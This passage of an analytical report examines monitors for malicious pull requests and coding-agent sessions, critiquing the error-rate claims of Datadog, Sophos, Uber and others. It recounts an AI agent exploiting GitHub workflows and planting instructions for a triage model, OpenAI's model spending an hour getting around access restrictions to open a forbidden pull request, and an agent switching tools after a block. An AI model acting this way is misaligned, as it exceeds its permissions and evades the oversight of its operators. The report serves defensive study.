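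Better instructions plausibly made a large difference. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with five ways of prompting in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. The average F1-score was 0.74 when the prompt contained no examples and 0.23 when it contained a few. The typical error was a false alarm, as it was for Datadog at first. Precision was below 0.5 in 51% of the configurations, while recall was that low in only 1.6%. However, the detection test used just 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, and one model's score went from 0 to 1 when the researchers changed only its randomness setting. They recommend using language models to choose packages for human review, as Datadog uses BewAIre to choose pull requests.

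### What a few hundred pull requests can establish

BewAIre's performance figures come from Datadog, which is turning the scanner into a product. Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen write in *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection* that it is available to customers in Preview, a trial stage before general release. They say continual tuning keeps false positives low, but give no rate.

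Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.3% on "hundreds of PRs", a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, and a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Hundreds of pull requests are too few to establish that false-positive rate. One false alarm among 500 harmless pull requests would be a rate of 0.2%. Even with no false alarms among the 500, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 false alarms a week at Datadog. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 harmless pull requests without a false alarm.

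Datadog receives about 10,000 pull requests a week, so running the scanner in shadow mode could have provided enough data to estimate its false alarm rate. Twelve weeks would yield about 120,000, and 36 false alarms among them would put the true rate between roughly 0.02% and 0.04%. Datadog may have calculated its figure this way, but Lamb and colleagues list it among the results on a curated dataset.

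Recall is missing from the published figures, but the others give a rough idea of it. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, $r$, and the share of harmless changes that the detector correctly leaves alone, which is one minus the false-positive rate, $f$:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.935 and $f$ to 0.0003 gives a recall of 0.87. If both figures describe the same data, BewAIre missed up to about one in eight malicious pull requests.

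That estimate is probably based on only a few malicious pull requests. Suppose the dataset had 500 pull requests, 26 of them malicious, and BewAIre caught 23 with no false alarms. Its accuracy would be 99.4% and its balanced accuracy 94.2%, close to the published figures. But catching 23 out of 26 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 70% to 98%.

Lamb and colleagues also report that BewAIre detected every malicious commit in a collection of known npm package attacks. The model may have read about some of these attacks during training. Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing older malicious packages with ones published after the release of two models. F1-scores were 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points lower on the newer packages, so prior knowledge may help a little but does not explain most of the performance. Datadog's own tuning is a bigger concern, because the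 team kept adding false alarms and new attacks to its dataset, and Lamb and colleagues don't mention a separate set held back for a final test.

Even if the figures are right, most alerts could be false because malicious pull requests are rare. If one pull request in 10,000 were malicious, about 22% of alerts would be real. Checking the rest would take half an hour a week, which a company of this size can easily spare.

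Zhao and colleagues' large test gives some idea of how a similar method performs on unfamiliar code. Their detector flagged 1,553 of about 120,000 GitHub repositories. Experienced reviewers rejected 502 of these as false alarms, many of them legitimate remote administration or monitoring tools that behave much like malware. Another 487 were openly labeled as security research or something similar, which left 564 new malicious repositories. The false-positive rate was only about 0.4%, but almost a third of the flags were wrong, even though the researchers had chosen repositories with suspicious patterns of popularity. A 0.4% rate would give Datadog about 40 false alarms a week. Pull requests are smaller than repositories, and Datadog tuned BewAIre to its own code, so a lower rate there is plausible. A new customer with different habits is likely to get more false alarms at first.

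### The attack of 27 February 2026

Hackerbot-claw targeted GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows. A workflow might test each new pull request or update its labels, and it often has access to passwords or permission to change the repository. If a workflow handles a stranger's text unsafely, the stranger may be able to run commands with the same access. This can happen before anyone reviews or merges the pull request.

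The agent's GitHub account was created on 20 February, and its profile described the agent as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen and colleagues counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes attacks on seven repositories, but his count of those where commands ran varies between passages, from at least four to five to at least six. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) gives five. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for workflows.

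Hamsen and colleagues published this timeline of the attack on Datadog. The alert time comes from elsewhere in their post.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The agent opens a pull request in datadog-iac-scanner, a public repository |
| 05:26:42 | A workflow runs the agent's command, which fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre raises an alert |
| 05:44:30 | The agent opens a second pull request |
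| 05:44:45 | Its command runs |
| 05:46:45 | The agent pushes a harmless commit to the repository |
| About 07:28 and 07:42 | The agent opens two issues in another repository, with instructions meant to manipulate the AI model that sorts incoming issues. The model ignores them |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix for the workflow |

BewAIre flagged both malicious pull requests, but the first alert came 16 seconds after the command had run. The delay was harmless only because that command failed. Datadog then had almost 18 minutes' warning before the second command, but evidently nobody blocked the account or switched off the workflow in that time. Eighteen minutes is not long for someone to notice an alert, work out what the attacker is trying to do, and find the flaw.

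A faster alert would not have solved this problem, because a person would still have had to act on it, and the second command ran only 15 seconds after its pull request appeared. A project could instead make workflows wait for the scanner's result before they run on an outsider's pull request. Judging by the first alert, contributors would wait about half a minute, and at three false alarms a week, the scanner would hold up few of them by mistake. Hamsen and colleagues do not describe such a gate.

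The alert was more useful for the investigation. It led the team to the flaw, which was fixed eleven hours after the first alert according to Datadog's own timeline, slower than the nine hours Sharma praises the company for. The published timeline doesn't show whether anyone disabled the workflow earlier. If nobody did, other attackers could have used the same flaw until the fix.

### Permissions that contained the damage

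The second command gave the agent the workflow's permission to write to the repository, which it used to create a branch and push the harmless commit. It could not change the main branch, because Datadog requires pull requests for such changes across the organisation and does not let workflows create or approve them. Another rule protected the tags that mark software versions. The team confirmed that no critical secrets were exposed.

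These limits would have protected the main branch even if BewAIre had missed both pull requests. The workflow's permissions were too broad to be safe, and Sharma reports that the fix made eight workflow files read-only and restricted who could trigger the vulnerable one.

Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, fared worse. Someone used a stolen token to make its repository private and delete years of releases. Sharma attributes this to hackerbot-claw, but a timeline based on GitHub's audit logs casts doubt on that. According to Robert's blog summary of the timeline, someone was already misusing the token 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request there. Whoever was responsible, the damage they could do depended on the token's permissions. According to *CI/CD pipeline abuse* (Ayenson, 2026), a later attack that grew out of the theft exposed 33,000 secrets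 on nearly 7,000 machines.

Detection and containment therefore protect against different failures. Tight permissions would have done little against the XZ Utils backdoor, because JiaT75 had a maintainer's right to merge and release code. Only a person or tool that understood the change could have stopped it. At Datadog, the permissions took effect immediately, while the alert still needed a person to act on it. A later Datadog post recommends checking workflows for such flaws before merging them, because a monitor detects an attack only after the vulnerable workflow is in use.

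### Elastic's patterns and model

Elastic, a search and security software company, released the free CI/CD Abuse Detector two months after the attack. It covers a narrower range of changes than BewAIre, checking only files that control automated jobs, builds, releases or developers' editors. According to Ayenson, it then uses more than 50 pattern rules to search the diffs for known warning signs, such as a workflow that requests broader permissions.

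The rules' results are only evidence for a Claude model, which also receives the diff, the author's profile and the commit's metadata, and returns a severity, its confidence and its reasons. A rule can point the model to a detail it might overlook, and the model can dismiss a match that has an innocent explanation, such as a download of a well-known tool. The author's profile includes the account's age and past contributions, which are among the trust signals that Anomalicious used.

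By default, the detector only raises alerts, and only for changes it rates as high severity or worse, but teams can configure it to block pull requests too, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source CI/CD abuse detector guards against stolen credential attacks*. Alerting without blocking is a sensible default because nobody has published the tool's false-positive rate. Ayenson reports tests on 19 malicious examples and four benign ones. Even if none of the four benign examples triggered an alert, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 50%. The malicious examples are modelled on incidents that the rules were designed to catch, so they don't show how the detector would handle a new kind of attack.

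The detector limits each file's diff to 10,000 characters to keep padding in one file from hiding a change in another. It doesn't read anything past that limit, whereas BewAIre would split the file. The detector's file selection leaves a larger gap, because the attack on Datadog used a file in a documentation folder, which doesn't seem to fit any of the categories Ayenson lists. Blocking the merge wouldn't have helped either, because both commands ran without a merge.

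### Why counts and sizes would have missed it

Hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests over four days, an average of four a day, while Kai Gritun opened seven a day and did no known harm. Datadog's scanner repository received only two of hackerbot-claw's pull requests, and an alarm based on frequency would have had no basis for flagging the first.

The changes were also small. Sharma describes a one-character edit in a Microsoft repository and a single blank line in RustPython, a version of the Python language. The Datadog commit would probably have broken only the trust rule in Anomalicious, since the list of sensitive files seems to leave out documentation. A hand calculation gives the commit a score of about 20%, too low for Anomalicious to flag it at either published setting.

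Content review needs no history, so it can work on an account's first change and on the first day of a new model. It also works the same way for people and agents, which avoids the problem of unsigned agent commits. In the refund example, a model could read the altered line in the deployment settings and judge what it does. Datadog points out that GitHub's audit logs don't record changes to code files, so a monitor that reads only those logs would miss the line.

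But a model that reads the content of a pull request has to be given the harmful text. In the Microsoft and RustPython attacks, that text was in the branch name, and a model that saw only the diff would have found an ordinary edit. Lamb and colleagues mention the author and repository type as examples of BewAIre's metadata, but not the branch name. Malicious dependencies are harder to catch because the harmful code is outside the diff, as in the event-stream attack. Zhao and colleagues list them among the attacks their detector misses.

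BewAIre is also limited to changes intended to cause harm, and the documentation for Datadog's detection rule excludes accidental vulnerabilities. That makes it suitable for detecting a hijacked agent or a stolen account, but not an agent that repeats a useless fix or deletes the wrong folder by mistake. BewAIre could also classify harmless code as benign when the agent was working outside its task, because detecting this would require information about the task. A frequency alarm or a rule about forbidden files could catch some of these cases.

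### The price of a verdict

An attacker's text can mislead a model that reads it. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of getting Claude Opus 4.6 to follow planted instructions in 100 attempts, and a 58.4% chance with the smaller Haiku 4.5 in ten. These figures do not come from tests of BewAIre, and newer models may do better. In another of hackerbot-claw's attacks, a Claude model reviewing a pull request detected the planted instructions and warned the maintainers. Still, a scanner's benign verdict on a stranger's code is weaker evidence because the stranger can try to mislead the model. Planted instructions do not affect a count of commits or changed lines.

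Datadog doesn't publish what BewAIre costs to run. Sharma reports that the Claude review just mentioned took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. At that price, 10,000 pull requests a week would cost $3,900, or about $200,000 a year. Zhao and colleagues spent about $338 on 120,000 repositories, or about $28 per 10,000 repositories, by sending only selected parts of the code to a cheap model. The Claude review was more thorough, taking 14 separate steps such as opening files, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Both methods cost much less than having people read every change, and counting commits costs almost nothing.

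Datadog's staff time may be harder for others to match. It had security engineers to label examples, check months of shadow-mode alerts and try to deceive the model. A volunteer could install Elastic's free template in an evening and pay for the model's use, but would have to work out its false-positive rate from their own alerts. For a small project, restricting what workflows can do on a stranger's pull request is probably a better first step, because it takes less work and doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert promptly.

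## Watching an agent's actions before it commits

Datadog's scanner, which reads submitted code, raised its first alert 16 seconds after hackerbot-claw's command ran. A monitor that waits for a pull request will often be late, because a coding agent does most of its work before it submits anything. In one session it may read hundreds of files, run commands, install packages and contact websites, and Git records none of this. If the agent that fixed the refund rounding had also read the shop's stored passwords and sent them to a stranger, its commit could have looked exactly the same.

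Two other records cover the session itself. The agent's own software usually keeps a *session log* of the user's instructions, the model's replies and each action. Security software on the computer can collect *telemetry*, a record of which programs ran, which files they opened and where they connected. Either could reveal the password theft, but it can be hard to spot because agents doing ordinary work often behave like intruders.

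### Ordinary work that resembles an attack

Sophos sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. In July 2026, it published *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of which detection rules coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had set off on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June. Some of these rules block an action, while others silently record it.

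Credential access (attempts to reach stored passwords and other login data) made up 56.2% of the blocking hits. Another 28.8% involved running code in ways attackers do. Among the silent rules, the largest categories were evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), the traffic attackers use to direct a machine they have taken over. Agents set off these rules by making network calls, starting other programs and writing unusual command lines.

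| What the agent did | Why defenders look for it | What Sophos could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, using an add-on that automates a browser, decrypted the browser's saved login data | Thieves do this to take over accounts | Almost certainly harmless |
| Claude Code closed the browser, ran a script that read its stored credentials, and listed those saved in Windows | The same reason | Suspicious enough for an analyst to investigate |
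| Codex tried to download an installer with one built-in Windows tool, then with another after Sophos's software blocked the first | Intruders fetch malware with these tools and change methods when blocked | The file was the official Python installer |
| Cursor tried to write a script into the folder of programs that start with Windows, and Sophos's software blocked it | Malware does this to survive a restart | Purpose unknown, because Sophos did not have the script |

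None of these actions has to change a line in the repository, so a commit monitor could miss all four. Defenders could once assume that whoever changed methods after a block was a live attacker, since a simple script would fail. The Codex case weakens that assumption, because agents now routinely change methods too.

Other alarms had more ordinary causes. One rule, more than five years old, detects a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents format their commands in a similar way, and Sophos has already tightened the rule. Another protection blocked programs with a low reputation, none of which appeared malicious. Some of them may have been programs that a developer had just compiled, which would have no reputation at all.

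### Shares without a rate

Sophos's percentages are shares of the alarms that occurred. Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents, so readers can't use the percentages to work out how often a typical agent raises an alarm. It also doesn't give a false-positive rate.

Sophos counted machines rather than individual events, and the total may be small. The three largest shares of blocking hits (the third is 4.1%) match counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73, and no smaller total fits all three. The shares for the four credential rules match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger totals could round to the same percentages, but that would be an odd coincidence if Sophos had counted thousands of machines. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump", and The Hacker News (2026) points out that they cover one company's customers.

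Sophos also has a commercial reason to present the alarms as a success. It writes that the protections work as designed, which is true in the narrow sense that the rule about browser credentials did detect a program decrypting them. But a developer whose Python download fails several times has experienced a false alarm.

Sophos proposes adjusting some rules for known agents but leaving others alone, because reading stored credentials is risky whoever does it. It also wants customers to decide what an agent may do on their machines. The Hacker News suggests that rules about running code could make exceptions for the agent's process, its working folder or downloads from reputable sites, while rules about credentials should still trigger. Companies can also disable the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts, which was on in the second case in the table.

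Some of these exceptions are safer than others. A hijacked agent runs under the same process name as a normal one, so an exception for everything Claude Code starts would also cover the hijacked session. An exception for downloads from python.org is much narrower. If the credential rules stay in place, the browser add-on won't work properly and its users will ask for an exception.

### A pull request that broke instructions

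Sophos's examples are mostly single actions that look bad. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes sequences whose steps may each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome the user would have forbidden.

The post describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, on a task from a public benchmark, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to open a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then opened the pull request in the public repository.

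A detector of unusual or malicious changes would probably have found little wrong with this pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but the code was useful enough that several later record-setting entries cite it. The mistake was opening the pull request at all, and nobody could recognise that without knowing the agent's instructions. A session monitor would have had access to those instructions and up to an hour to intervene.

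After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It restored limited access after training the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and adding a monitor that reviews the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of actions so far. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false.

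To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, but there were evidently some false alarms, since it says the first version was deliberately conservative and it has since worked on reducing unnecessary interruptions. The test also reused known failures, some of which may have shaped the safeguards, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. The severity ratings need some caution too, because in one missed case the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage because it timed out.

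### Detectors with published error rates

*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a similar monitor at Uber, which covers more than 7,200 of the company's computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. The monitor collects the user's request, the agent's stated reasoning and its use of outside tools. This makes mismatches visible, such as when a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts a website. A cheap model screens every event, and a second model investigates the suspicious ones, looking up company policies and the tools' source code where needed.

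On the researchers' own benchmark, the system detected 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. With only 260 tasks, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.1%, which would mean 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. On a public benchmark, the system detected every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks.

Detecting agents that are merely stuck may not require a language model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor based on a *finite-state machine*, a map of the kinds of step an agent takes and the order they come in. The monitor raises an alarm if the agent keeps cycling through the same steps, visits too few kinds of step, or takes the same kind of step five or more times in a row. On recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the monitor had an F1-score of 0.904 and intervened, on average, 32% of the way through a run. Unlike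 a daily limit on commits, it could stop a loop before the agent has submitted anything.

The strictest setting raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. On two other datasets, the map's categories were too coarse to separate failing runs from successful ones, and the monitor raised alarms too often. Failure here means that the agent did not complete its task, so the monitor might miss an agent that efficiently did something harmful.

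### An anomaly as one part of a score

Most unusual actions are harmless, so a monitor can treat an anomaly as weak evidence and act only when there is other evidence of a problem. The security tool grith does this by intercepting an AI agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a website, and adding up scores from several filters.

grith's *13. Behavioural anomaly*, from May 2026, describes a filter that compares each request with recent activity in the same session. It needs 200 requests before it starts scoring. A sudden burst, an unfamiliar kind of website or an odd hour then each adds between 1.0 and 1.5, up to a maximum of 3.0. The weight is small because, according to the documentation, anomaly detection without known cases to check against is the defence most prone to false alarms.

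Bayes' theorem gives a reason for adding scores. If $H$ means that a request is harmful and $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are independent signals, then

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\text{not }H\mid e)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and an anomaly is five times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The anomaly alone raises the chance of harm to only one in 20,000. If the request also sends a password to an outside address, which is a thousand times as common among harmful requests, the chance rises to about 5%. grith's scores are adjustable settings rather than measured ratios, so they follow this logic only loosely.

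Under the formula in grith's *Scoring rules*, also from May, actions with a total score below 3.0 were allowed, those with 8.0 or more were refused, and the rest went to a person for review. Three anomalies worth 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0 would add up to 3.5, which the cap reduces to 3.0. That is just enough to trigger a review, although according to the filter's own page, anomalies alone cannot do so.

By August the developers had rewritten the filter. grith's *14. Behavioural anomaly* explains that one version gave 3.0 to the first symbolic link (a file that points to another file) in any session. Installing JavaScript packages routinely creates a burst of such links, so users kept having to approve them. Because the score measured only novelty, it also fell to zero by about the seventh link, whatever the links did. The filter now scores only five kinds of request that change who or what has authority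 over something, such as changing a file's owner. It adds 3.0 if the session has never made that kind of request, 2.0 if such requests make up under 2% of the baseline, and 1.0 if under 5%.

Suppose Ines Okafor's agent has made 400 requests and now tries to change a file's owner for the first time. grith's *1. Operation risk scoring* gives any such change 5.0, and the anomaly adds 3.0, for a total of 8.0. According to grith's *Composite scoring*, the tool now refuses only requests that score above 8.0, so it holds this one for a person to decide, as it would have at 5.0. The anomaly changes the outcome only if another filter also matches. If that filter added 1.0, the request would score 6.0 without the anomaly and be held, or 9.0 with it and be refused.

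The distinction between review and refusal disappears when nobody is there to answer. grith's *The quarantine digest* says that a held request is refused after 300 seconds without an answer, or immediately if the session has no terminal or other screen to show a prompt. If Okafor started the agent before going to bed, an overnight job may fail over one harmless request. Many companies do the opposite and let the agent continue. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, reported in PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 24% said they only log it when an agent goes beyond its job, while 38% wait for a person's approval and 11% automatically block the agent.

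### Session records and commits compared

| | Commit | Session log | Computer telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | After the work | During the session, if a monitor reads it live | As each program runs |
| Detail | Final files and a message | Instructions, stated reasoning, actions and results | Programs, files and connections, without the reasons |
| Privacy | Mostly code and names | Private requests, file contents, sometimes passwords | Can include the person's own activity |
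| Volume | One record per change | Possibly hundreds of actions per change | Several processes per action |
| Who holds it | Anyone with a copy of the repository | The developer, the employer or the agent's provider | The employer and often a security company |

Uber's sensor collects session logs once an hour, so an agent may finish and submit its work before the sensor collects its log. The company therefore uses separate checks inside the agents' software to block serious credential leaks immediately.

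Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports that Sysdig, which sells such monitoring, sees about seven operating-system processes for every action in an agent's log. A session with 400 actions would then produce about 2,800 processes and perhaps a single commit. If Uber's 10,000 daily sessions averaged 400 actions each, they would contain four million actions. Even at the 0.03% false-positive rate that Datadog reports for pull requests, judging each action separately would produce 1,200 false alarms a day, while judging each session as a whole would produce three. Judging whole sessions would therefore leave far fewer false alarms to check, but a verdict at the end of a session comes too late to stop any of its actions.

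The extra telemetry is useful because an agent's log may list a command but not the other programs that the command started. Sysdig also claims that a compromised agent can't tamper with the operating-system record. A log stored in ordinary files on the developer's computer is less protected.

More detailed session logs also contain more private material. A developer may paste a customer's data into a request, and anyone who collects the logs also gets that data. Some tools limit this exposure. grith removes detected secrets from its stored summaries. Sage, an open-source tool that checks agents' actions, keeps commands and source code on the user's machine, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer* (2026). It sends out only hashes, short codes computed from web addresses and packages, which a reputation service can compare with codes for known threats.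 Keeping data on the user's machine protects privacy better than collecting it centrally, but an investigator would have less evidence after an attack.

### Linking a commit to its session

The two records are more useful together. Suppose the odd line in the refund commit raises a time limit in the deployment settings. If the session log shows the new tests timing out just before the edit, the change has an innocent explanation. If the agent had just read a web page containing instructions to change the setting, an intruder may have steered it. If Okafor asked the agent for the change, it was part of the agent's task.

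An investigator could also start from the session. If telemetry shows that an agent read a password store at 01:50, a link from the session to its commits would identify every later change that needs checking. Comparing the files at the end of the session with those in the commit would show whether someone edited the agent's work before submitting it. The log could also show which model was running, which is often unclear from an account's history.

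GitHub already includes such a link in the commit messages of Copilot's agent. The commit's signature covers the message, so nobody can replace the link without invalidating the signature. Investigators still have to trust GitHub to have kept the linked log intact, because the signature doesn't cover it. GitHub (2026) announced in March that the logs also show the agent's setup, including the start of its firewall if the user has enabled one. These entries could help explain how an agent reached a website it should not have been able to contact.

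Commits from agents on a developer's own computer may have no link to the sessions that produced them. An investigator then has to match them by time, machine and file contents, which becomes unreliable if two agents were working on the same project at once. A company could avoid this by writing each commit's ID into the session log. It would also have to record the new ID whenever a squash merge replaces the old commits.

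Even a complete log leaves some doubt about why an agent acted, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what caused its action. The order of events is therefore better evidence than the explanation. For a public project, getting the log is the harder problem. A maintainer who receives an odd pull request from a stranger would have to ask for the session log, and the stranger could reasonably refuse because it contains private work.
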